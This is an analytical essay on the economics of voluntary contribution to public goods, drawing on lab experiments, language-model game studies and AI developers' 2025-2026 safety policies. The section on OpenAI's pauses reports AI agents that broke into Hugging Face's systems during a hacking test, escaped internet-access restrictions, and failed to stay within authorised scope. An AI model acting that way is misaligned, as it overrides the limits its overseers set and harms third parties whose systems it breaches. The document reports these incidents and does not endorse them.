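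But a low-return member can do better by refusing, as the next table shows.

| High-return members require | Low-return members | Who gives | Each high-return member earns | Each low-return member earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 givers | Require 4 givers | Everyone | 28 | 12 |
| 2 givers | Refuse | The high-return pair | 14 | 16 |
| 4 givers | Require 4 givers | Everyone | 28 | 12 |
| 4 givers | Refuse | Nobody | 10 | 10 |

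When the high-return members require only two givers, the low-return members earn 16 by refusing and 12 by joining. When the high-return members require four givers, the low-return members earn only 10 by refusing, so they should join. A high-return member who wants the others to contribute should therefore ask for more partners than they need.

But holding out for four is risky. If the low-return members still refuse, the high-return pair earn 10 each when they could have had 14 by lowering their demand. The low-return members know this and may wait for them to give in. Everyone giving and only the high-return pair giving are both equilibria, and the rules alone don't determine which one the group will reach.

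The conditional pledge protects high-return members from giving alone. It also stops the slow decline in giving that occurs when conditional cooperators match one another imperfectly, because the pledge fixes what each person will do. *Coalitions Improve the Coordination and Provision of Public Goods* (Ball, Sarangi and Upadhyay, 2025) lists the mechanism among the methods that raise contributions. It also matters to high-return members who makes the extra contributions, since total giving would rise even if the pledges brought only the high-return members together.

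### Joining a coalition and voting

A coalition can bind its members by a vote instead. In the game Ball and colleagues studied, players first decided whether to join and then learned how many others had joined. The members voted on whether to contribute, with a tie counting as a yes, and the result bound all of them. Players outside the coalition decided for themselves.

The players had equal returns but differed in their concern for others. In the model, each player puts a weight between 0 and 1 on their own earnings and the rest on the earnings of whoever earns least. A player joins and votes to contribute if the weight on their own earnings is no larger than the return. If the weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 30 percent of players join when the return is 0.3 and about 70 percent when it is 0.7.

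Players in the experiment contributed more when they could form a coalition, as the model predicted, and coalitions were larger when the return was higher. Part of the benefit comes from sorting. People who join reveal that they are probably willing to give, and they don't have to worry that they are unknowingly the only contributor.

Some older models predict the opposite, that higher returns lead to smaller coalitions. In the example above, two members with a return of 0.7 gain from forming a coalition by themselves, while members with a return of 0.3 gain only if all four join. Once the smaller coalition exists, outsiders benefit without paying, and its members would not profit from threatening to dissolve it. Both views may be partly right for a group with unequal returns. High-return members would be more willing to join, but that would make it easier for the others to stay out. Ball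 and colleagues did not test this, because everyone in a group had the same return.

### A minimum that everyone must give

Another rule lets each member propose a minimum contribution, then makes the lowest proposal binding on everyone. Nobody has to give more than they proposed, so it is safe to propose a high figure. But the member who gains least from the good may propose a low one, which would then set the minimum for everyone.

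Whether this happens depends on the cost of giving. In the linear group, even low-return members should propose the maximum, because with a return of 0.3 they gain when everyone gives more. If their return were 0.2, they would lose and should propose zero.

The conflict is less stark when each additional unit costs a member more to give than the last. Suppose giving q units costs a member q²/10 tokens, while returns remain 0.7 and 0.3. The table shows what members earn from the project after paying for their contributions.

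| Rule | High-return members give | Low-return members give | Each high-return member gains | Each low-return member gains | Group gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone decides alone | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5.8 | 2.8 | 17.1 |
| Lowest proposed minimum | 6 | 6 | 13.2 | 3.6 | 33.6 |
| Best outcome for the group | 10 | 10 | 18 | 2 | 40 |

A high-return member would like the common minimum to be 14 and a low-return member would like it to be 6, so the binding minimum is 6. The group still achieves nearly three-quarters of the possible improvement. If the high-return members forced the minimum up to 10, the low-return members would earn less than with no rule.

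Members could also propose a level for the whole project and divide the cost in proportion to returns. High-return members would then limit the level, stopping at 10 units each while low-return members gave about 4.3. The group would gain about 33.5 tokens, almost the same as with the equal minimum, but high-return members would gain 10 each and low-return members 6.7. Requiring more from those who gain more therefore gives low-return members a larger share of the benefits, though it needn't increase the total.

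In *The impact of burden sharing rules on the voluntary provision of public goods*, Kesternich, Lange and Sturm (2014) tested rules based on the lowest proposal, using groups whose members benefited unequally from the good. The rules significantly raised earnings compared with ordinary voluntary giving. Ball and colleagues describe similar success in experiments where a minimum contribution applied only to members of a coalition. A low binding minimum can thus be worth accepting even for members who would prefer a much higher one.

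These rules need someone to enforce them. In the laboratory, the computer or the experimenter collects the tokens, so a member who has accepted a minimum cannot secretly give less. Without enforcement, the members would be playing the ordinary game again.

### Missing the target and losing one's savings

In a collective-risk game, players start with money and may lose it if the group gives too little, whereas in the games described so far a group that fails only misses a gain. Manfred Milinski and his colleagues introduced the design in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). Six players had €40 each and could give €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group gave €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it gave less, they lost their remaining money with a known probability, and nobody got a refund.

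An equal share of the target is €20. A player who cares only about expected earnings does better to pay it when the risk is 90 percent, because keeping €20 for certain is better than a one-in-ten chance of keeping €40. At 50 percent the two options are worth the same, and at 10 percent taking the risk is worth more.

A higher risk made groups more likely to reach the target. Five of the ten groups that faced a 90 percent risk succeeded, compared with one of ten at 50 percent and none at 10 percent. The other five groups at 90 percent failed even though success would have left every member better off.

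Groups can succeed even when their members have unequal savings. In an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues (2011), as summarised by Ball and colleagues, members started with unequal amounts, and the groups that reached the target had removed the inequality over time. Richer members can make up for poorer ones because they stand to lose at least as much if the group misses the target.

### When some members face a greater risk

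If members face different risks, they gain different amounts from preventing the same disaster. Suppose three members of Milinski's group would have a 90 percent chance of losing their savings and the other three a 30 percent chance. The table shows the most that each member would pay to remove the danger if they cared only about expected earnings. In every row, the group has €240 in total and needs €120.

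| Savings | Each high-risk member would pay | Each low-risk member would pay | All six would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| €40 each | €36 | €12 | €144 |
| High-risk members have €24, low-risk members €56 | €21.60 | €16.80 | €115.20 |
| High-risk members have €56, low-risk members €24 | €50.40 | €7.20 | €172.80 |

When all members have equal savings, asking each for €20 would fail, because the low-risk members would rather risk their savings than pay that much. The group can succeed only if the high-risk members pay at least €28 each, which together makes 70 percent of the total. Paying €28 leaves each of them with €12, three times what they could expect to keep if the group failed.

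When the high-risk members are also the poorer ones, no division of the cost would make everyone better off, because they cannot pay enough and the richer members have too little reason to cover the rest. When the high-risk members are the richer ones, they could fund the whole target themselves at €40 each and still come out ahead, much like the member of a privileged group who gains even by giving alone.

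In *Combined inequality in wealth and risk leads to disaster in the climate change game*, Burton-Chellew, May and West (2013) had people play games with unequal wealth and unequal risk. Groups did worst when the poorer members also faced the greater risk, as the calculation suggests they should. Of these experiments, this one most closely resembles a catastrophe that threatens some members more than others, because players could lose different amounts from the same failure.

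The result also shows why a greater stake may not be enough to get a good provided. A high-risk member has a strong reason to pay, but whether their payment covers the shortfall depends on how much they own and how large a share the others leave unpaid. A refund would return their money if the group missed its target, but it would not protect them from the disaster, so they would still be in a weak position to hold out for contributions from members with less to fear.

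## Whether the results carry over to firms and governments

Most players in these experiments were students who decided alone, with a few euros or dollars at stake. Firms and governments decide through teams, often led by experienced people, and have far more to lose. When one of them slows down for safety, its rivals may benefit, may be unable to check what it has done, and may doubt that the danger justifies doing the same.

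### Teams instead of individuals

In most games that economists have studied, teams act more selfishly than individuals. *Teams in a public goods experiment with punishment* (Auerswald, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) tested whether this also holds in public goods games. The figures below come from the working-paper version, *Teams Punish Less* (2013), which reports on 280 students in Mannheim.

Each group had four individuals or four teams of three. Every individual or team had 20 tokens per round and a return of 0.4. Teammates proposed contributions by computer until two of them named the same number or, in half the teams, until all three did. Each teammate received the team's full earnings, so a team member had the same incentives as someone playing alone. The groups played ten rounds without punishment and then ten with it.

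| Average per round, in tokens | Individuals | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution, no punishment | 7.6 | 9.4 |
| Earnings, no punishment | 24.5 | 25.3 |
| Contribution, with punishment | 14.9 | 15.6 |
| Spent on punishing others | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Earnings, with punishment | 24.5 | 27.0 |

Without punishment, teams gave about a quarter more than individuals, although Auerswald and colleagues had expected them to give less. With punishment, teams and individuals gave similar amounts, but teams earned more because they punished half as much. There were only ten groups of individuals, so the size of these differences is uncertain. All players also got the same return from the good, so the experiment doesn't show how a team responds to rivals who gain less from it.

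Another experiment found that teams cooperated better than individuals when they could use sanctions, but its teams punished low contributors more often. *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games* (Kamei and Tabero, 2025) let punished players retaliate and found that sanctions then had only modest effects for both teams and individuals.

Three students who share the same earnings are very different from a firm with shareholders or a government with voters. In *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, Hamman, Weber and Woon let groups elect a leader to decide on contributions. The groups provided the good in full, mainly because they elected leaders who cared about everyone and replaced those who didn't. In some groups, however, a bare majority exploited the rest. Elections may therefore help a country to provide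 its own public goods. But when countries share a public good, each leader controls only one country's contribution, and voters may prefer a leader who leaves other countries to contribute.

### Legislators and larger stakes

In *How Do Public Goods Providers Play Public Goods Games?*, Butler and Kousser (2015) compared 37 American state legislators with 31 students at Yale. Players sat at tables of four or five, and each took between 0 and 100 points from a common fund. The experimenters usually doubled whatever remained and divided it equally, so each point left in the fund returned 0.5 points to each player at a table of four, or 0.4 at a table of five.

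Legislators took 16.4 points on average and students took 25.2, a difference significant only at the 10 percent level. A few legislators always took nearly everything. Four minutes of discussion reduced the students' average from 24 points to 9. The legislators' average fell only from 16 to 12, which was not significant. The legislators may have had less room to improve because they took less to begin with.

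The legislators had several reasons to appear cooperative that were unrelated to their experience in office. They played face to face with people they might work with again, and the programme had told them in advance that the session was about cooperation. Both samples played for a university scholarship fund, at a dollar per 100 points, so nobody lost their own money by giving. The study is therefore weak evidence of how legislators would behave when their own state or party stands to lose something by contributing.

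Higher stakes seem to have little effect on how much people give, at least within the range experimenters can afford. In *Does stake size matter for cooperation and punishment?* (Kocher, Martinsson and Visser, 2006), 120 high school students in Cape Town played a single round with a return of 0.5. Some students received five times as much money per token as the others, enough to earn roughly a day's pay for each hour of the session. They gave 32.9 percent of their tokens, compared with 34.4 percent at the lower stakes. When players could punish each other, the figures were 40.9 and 41.2 percent. Neither difference was significant, but a sample of this size could miss a moderate effect.

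Higher stakes did change behavior in a trust game, in which one player sends money to another, who may return some of it. Johansson-Stenman, Mahmud and Martinsson (2005), in *Does stake size matter in trust games*, found that people in rural Bangladesh sent a significantly smaller share when the stakes were higher, though most still sent a substantial fraction. In all these experiments, the worst outcome for a player was going home with less money. A firm that falls behind its competitors may go out of business, and people may respond differently to that threat than to a smaller payment.

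### When giving strengthens a rival

In the standard game, a member who gives a token loses only the token. An AI developer that moves staff and computing power from product development to safety may also lose customers or its technical lead. To see how this changes the incentives, suppose each token given costs the giver an additional k in lost competitive position:

gain from giving one token alone = own return − 1 − k

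A member with a return of 1.5 therefore gives alone only if k is below 0.5. If k is higher, a privileged group becomes an ordinary social dilemma, even though the member values the good as much as before.

The table illustrates a group of three with returns of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, on the assumption that the two rivals share whatever position the giver loses. It does not estimate k for any real developer.

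| k | High-return member's gain from giving a token alone | Each low-return member's gain from that token | Gains if all three give a token (high-return / each low-return) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 / 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 3.5 / 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 3.5 / 0.5 |
| 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.9 | 3.5 / 0.5 |

The last column stays the same because nobody gains or loses position when all three give equally. The competitive loss therefore makes giving alone less attractive without reducing the benefits of an agreement. It also gives the high-return member more bargaining power. With k at 0.8, that member gains 0.3 by withholding a token and leaves each of the others 0.9 worse off, so a threat to stop giving is credible. Without the competitive loss, withholding the token would leave the high-return member 0.5 worse off.

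### An experiment framed as an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play the role of companies racing to develop a technology. They analysed 338 participants, matched in pairs. In each round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the player who had gone further won 100 points.

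Unsafe choices also earned more in each round. Each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe risked losing everything they had earned in the race. The probability of that loss was a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. Players who tied for first place split the prize and faced the same kind of risk.

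Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to test whether people chose Unsafe less often when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60. They found no difference, and people's willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices either.

The payoffs may help explain the first result. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player who does the same earns 59 points. Choosing Unsafe once wins the whole prize and, when the maximum risk is 90 percent, adds only a 10 percent chance of losing everything. Expected earnings rise to about 99 points, or 103 when the maximum risk is 60 percent. Choosing Unsafe once was therefore tempting in both treatments, unless the rival responded.

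In unplanned analyses, Fernández Domingos and Han found that players did seem to respond to their rivals' choices. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This resembles conditional cooperation, although the analysis cannot show that the rival's choice caused the player's.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this pattern was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates suggest that those further behind were slightly less likely to choose Unsafe again. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show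 how people would have behaved without competition.

In this game, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so safety was not a public good. The experiment is evidence about how people react to a reckless competitor, but it does not show how much they would sacrifice to protect others.

### Why developers might race at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a formal model of firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. In the model, firms divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms devote a larger share to speed, and the risk of a shared catastrophe rises.

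If there are enough firms, they race to build AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. For example, suppose the first developer to succeed gains 10, but has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster in which every developer loses 100. Success is then worth 10 − 20, or −10 on average. A developer that drops out can still expect to lose 20 if a rival succeeds. Each developer would therefore prefer that nobody built the system, but would rather build it than let a rival do so.

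In this model, one firm's caution can change what its rivals want to do, whereas in the linear public goods game a contribution leaves the other players' best choice unchanged. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the researchers work, a firm that credibly commits to slower and safer development leads its competitors to slow down too. Under the model, developers who worry about catastrophe therefore have a reason to act first, provided that rivals believe the commitment will last. The model also implies that extra resources make firms safer when there are few firms and riskier when there are many. These results follow from the model's assumptions, and the researchers did not test them on people or firms.

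### Effort that rivals cannot see

The players in the race experiment saw each other's choices, progress and accumulated risk. AI developers can see when a rival releases a product, but they can less easily tell how much work went into making it safe.

If some safety work goes unseen, conditional cooperators may think that others are doing less than they are. Giving then declines even if everyone fully matches what they see, much as it does when people match imperfectly. If members see only 90 percent of what the others give, giving falls to 59 percent of its original level after five rounds. If members can claim credit for work they have not done, the others may match contributions that were never made, or stop believing any claim.

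Mistakes also cause trouble when players respond to each other's last move. Fernández Domingos and Han's model includes players who start with Safe and then copy their rival. If one of two such players mistakes a Safe choice for an Unsafe one, they take turns choosing Unsafe until another mistake occurs. If that mistake also makes a Safe choice look Unsafe, both players then choose Unsafe.

Fernández Domingos and Han recommend greater transparency, but their experiment did not vary what players could see. Their results suggest that transparency could help or harm. A developer may be reassured if it sees that a rival is careful, but it may cut corners itself if it sees the rival doing so.

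### When the least careful developer matters most

In the linear game, the benefit depends on the total contributed, so one player can make up for another who contributes nothing. This may describe AI safety poorly if a single careless developer can cause a disaster.

In the earlier group of four, each member has 10 tokens, and their returns are 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. In the usual version, the project pays out according to total contributions. In a "weakest-link" version, it pays as if everyone had given only as much as the lowest contributor. The table shows what happens if everyone gives 10 tokens, and if one low-return member gives nothing while the others still give 10.

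| | Total counts | Lowest contribution counts |
|---|---|---|
| Each low-return member's earnings if everyone gives | 12 | 12 |
| Earnings of a low-return member who gives nothing | 19 | 10 |
| Each high-return member's earnings in that case | 21 | 0 |

The low-return member gains 7 tokens by giving nothing when the good depends on total contributions, but loses 2 tokens by doing so when it depends on the lowest contribution. Free-riding is then no longer the dominant strategy. Each member wants to match the lowest contribution they expect from the others, and the group's problem is to coordinate on a high level.

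Under the weakest-link rule, however, a member with a low return can do much more harm. A member with a return of 0.2 would earn 8 tokens if everyone gave and 10 by giving nothing, so that member would give nothing and the project would fail for the whole group. The high-return members could not make up for this by giving more themselves. They would do better to pay that member slightly more than 2 tokens to contribute, since each of them earns 28 tokens if the project succeeds and at most 10 if it fails.

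The danger is probably somewhere between these two versions. Suppose three developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster and a fourth has a 20 percent chance, and these risks are independent. The total risk is about 22 percent. If the three careful developers eliminated their own risk, the total would fall only to 20 percent. Halving the fourth developer's risk would reduce it to about 13 percent. A developer that worries more than others may therefore reduce the total risk more by helping a careless rival than by perfecting its own precautions, as long as the help does not also speed up the rival's work.

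Some safety research has the opposite structure, because one developer can solve a problem and publish the solution for everyone. A developer that gains enough from the solution may pay for it alone, but each developer may also wait for another to do so.

### Disagreement about the size of the risk

Experimenters usually tell players what the good is worth to them, or at least the odds, as in Konstanz. AI developers have to judge for themselves how likely a catastrophe is.

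Suppose two developers would lose equally from a catastrophe, but one thinks it has a 10 percent chance of happening and the other a 1 percent chance. If both think that safety work would reduce the risk by the same proportion, the first expects ten times the return. In a group of four, they might expect returns of 0.7 and 0.07 for each unit anyone contributes. The sceptic would then expect to lose even if everyone contributed one unit, because it would get back only 0.28. The worried developer might think they are in a social dilemma that an agreement could solve, while the sceptic sees no reason for an agreement. Evidence that changed the sceptic's mind could do more than a larger contribution from the worried developer.

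Butler and Kousser tested a related situation in which only some people at a table knew how much the common fund would grow. When legislators learned privately that it would grow by only half, they took 39.4 more points than when everyone knew it would triple. Students in the same position reacted much less. Part of the legislators' reaction must come from the lower return, since players also took more when everyone knew the fund would grow by only half. Still, the result suggests that people who privately learn that a good is worth less may cut their contributions sharply while others keep giving.

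*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of a race to AGI, assumes two players in identical positions. It proposes an extension in which they invest different amounts in safety, so that one player's system is more likely to be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. One system would then be more dangerous than the other, but the developers would not disagree about the danger.

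### Games played by language models

Researchers have also had language models play public goods games and prisoner's dilemmas, which is faster and cheaper than recruiting people. The results vary greatly between models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 percent. In earlier experiments with one-shot games, people cooperated about 37 percent of the time on average.

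Cooperation rates also changed between generations of models, so one model's results are a poor guide even to its successor's. The rate fell from 50.3 to 1.5 percent among OpenAI's smallest models and rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent in Google's Flash series.

Other studies show that training and instructions strongly affect how much AI models cooperate. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained to reason before answering become free riders in public goods games. In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026), small models cooperated much more when their instructions stressed benefits to society.

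*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds. The table shows how often copies that could see up to 40 past rounds cooperated as the incentive to do so weakened.

| Game | Change in incentive | Before this training | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
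| Public goods game | Return falls from 0.8 to 0.4 | 60% → 57% | 42% → 31% |
| One volunteer is enough | Cost rises from 12.5 to 87.5 percent of the benefit | 81% → 70% | 46% → 34% |
| A set number must join | Extra reward for success falls from 40 to 5 percent | 87% → 87% | 85% → 76% |

Like people, the trained models gave more when the return was higher. They also cooperated far more often when a project needed a set number of contributors than in the ordinary public goods game. But every player in the public goods game had the same return, so the game did not test how a model treats partners who gain less.

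Teo (2026) compares models with people more closely in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft that tested one older family of models. Teo used a standard public goods game with a return of 0.4 and compared the results with those of 96 people in St. Gallen. When filling in a contribution schedule, the largest model raised its contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token in the others' average, close to the range Teo gives for human conditional cooperators. In the repeated game, however, the people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size.

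Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, found a similar mismatch between models and people. People cooperated 28.5 percent of the time in one of the study's two set-ups, while several models cooperated more than 80 percent of the time. Gao and Raffo concluded that open-source models are not yet reliable substitutes for human participants.

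Games played by AI models cannot show how a company or a government would act, because a model playing that role has no budget to protect and no shareholders or voters who could replace it. The games are more useful as evidence about AI systems that may one day negotiate or buy things for their owners. They can also help an experimenter find unclear instructions before paying people to take part.

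## AI developers and governments with unequal concern about risk

Several AI developers publish policies on what they will do as their models become more dangerous, and some of these policies include conditions about rivals. Such a condition resembles a row in a player's contribution schedule. There is also evidence from 2026 of how the companies acted when caution required significant sacrifices.

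This record is weaker evidence about motives than an experiment would be. It covers only a few companies, their concern about risk was not randomly assigned, and their decisions coincided with accidents, lawsuits and stock-market plans. Still, the order of events and what companies gave up at each step make some explanations more likely than others.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company wrote at the time that it would have to pause training temporarily if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. In version 2.1 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company still promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without safeguards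 that kept the risk acceptable. A player who made this promise would enter the same high contribution in every row of the schedule, however little the others gave.

Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in February 2026. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect in July, gives the reasons. The company argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

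The remaining commitments depend on competitors and apply to "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or help double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
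| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed the competitors' precautions, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close and cannot show that the risk is contained | No specific commitment, though Anthropic would strongly consider a pause |

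The second row is an unusual form of conditional cooperation, because one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the commitment, however careful the others are. Players in the Zurich experiments responded instead to the average of what others gave. The first row depends little on what rivals give. It calls for caution when a delay would weaken Anthropic's competitive position the least.

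The second commitment is weaker still because it requires strong evidence. Suppose four competitors are all careful, and Anthropic has an independent 80 percent chance of obtaining strong evidence about each. It would have strong evidence about all four only 41 percent of the time, so the commitment would usually not apply even though every competitor was careful. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

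Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so the change, which looks like withdrawal, was a response to what it expected of others. Players in Konstanz similarly gave less when unequal returns seemed to make them pessimistic. A less flattering explanation is that the promise was about to become burdensome. Anthropic's response would distinguish the two explanations if competitors showed that they had contained the risk, because only a conditional cooperator would then match them.

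Critics of the change disagree about how much Anthropic's openness about it matters. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the forum LessWrong, called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had basically given up hard commitments, but he thought admitting this was better than quietly breaking them later.

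### Conditions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, so these terms may change.

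OpenAI's clause lets it do less if rivals do less, but does not commit it to do more if they do more. Unlike most conditional cooperators, OpenAI must still stay more protective than the rival it is responding to. If two developers both had this limit, neither could use the other's cuts to justify going lower. A developer without such a clause could still lead both of them to cut their safeguards to just above its own level. Each company would also judge for itself which safeguards were more protective.

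Google DeepMind described the measures in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* as recommendations for the whole industry. It warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This is a statement of conditional cooperation, but rivals cannot tell from it how much they would have to do or what Google DeepMind would do in return.

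### OpenAI's pauses

During a test of their hacking ability in July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later reported in *Path to Astra* that it had paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

In September another agent got around restrictions on its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

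None of this looks like matching. Each pause followed a failure of OpenAI's own systems, and the company did not present it as a response to a rival's restraint. OpenAI may have been protecting the public, but it also had selfish reasons to stop. A product that exceeds its instructions is harder to sell. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California also sued the company in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

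In the terms of the public goods game, OpenAI's return from fixing this problem may have been above 1. If so, a company that cared only about money would also have paused. To tell whether OpenAI was public-spirited, we would need to know whether it held back for longer than its own legal and commercial interests required. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by late November. That is consistent with either a selfish pause or a public-spirited one that ended when the company had fixed the problem.

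### A pledge that OpenAI matched in part

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that each leading developer give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. He committed Anthropic to this whatever others did. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same day to do likewise.

Anthropic began the programme about five weeks after the pledge and OpenAI about nine weeks after it. The table compares what they offered.

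| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November |
| Evaluators | METR, with narrower roles for others | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Tools and systems broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Models, code, data and documents chosen for each assessment |
| Contact with staff | Employees encouraged to share information as they would with colleagues | Restrictions on talking to employees who are not pre-approved |

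METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received office space and company hardware, and that METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can request only limited redactions, such as removing customer data. By contrast, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project restricted to one set of OpenAI's internal tests.

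Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, said in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) that only two of OpenAI's assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the industry had no standards for such programmes and that it expected to deepen them over time. It also said that assessors could ask to speak to other employees.

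Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but concluded that it did not meet Altman's promise. OpenAI's response thus resembles that of a typical conditional cooperator, who only partly matches what others contribute. If OpenAI widens access in 2027, its response will look more like a slow match than a partial one.

Other pressures could have produced the same result. OpenAI presented its programme as part of an agreement with the White House, not as the fulfilment of Altman's pledge, and California filed its lawsuit the same week. Letting evaluators in is also a much smaller sacrifice than slowing development, so the episode does not show that OpenAI would match a larger one.

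Outside evaluators can help rivals see each other's efforts, but only up to a point. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate review that began before the September pledge, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In it, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help other developers go faster. Laboratory experiments can reveal players' contributions without this risk, but here complete openness could weaken the restraint it was meant to encourage.

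### Anthropic's delay

At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company used the time to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also said it had moved more than 100 employees from its main model-development teams to this work.

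The delay looks more like giving regardless of what others give than any other step in 2026. Amodei said no safety incident had caused it, and Anthropic did not make it conditional on others delaying too. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

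The delay looks smaller given how much Anthropic has sped up. METR found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). At that pace, a year's worth of earlier progress takes six months, or about seven and a half with the delay. A company's restraint is harder to measure than a player's contribution of tokens, because it depends on how fast the company would otherwise have gone, which outsiders can only estimate.

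Anthropic also took a small step alone and asked for a larger one from everyone. It began waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help develop the next one, with an exception for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is about a sixth to a quarter of that, as one would expect from a high-return member who does not gain enough to provide the good alone.

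Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, offers a commercial explanation for Amodei's earlier call to slow down. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A rule that slowed every company equally would preserve Anthropic's lead, so self-interest could explain why the company asked for one. Self-interest explains the delay less well, because a leader that slows down alone gives up part of its lead.

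The delay may have had other benefits. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that many people join Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that other companies become interested in a practice once recruits mention it. Amodei presents this as a way to spread good behaviour, but it also means that caution helps Anthropic hire. Better security could have reassured investors too.

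### Companies that kept going

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down together. An earlier ETV Bharat report says he pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #190* that Meta released another model, Muse Wonder, in October. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

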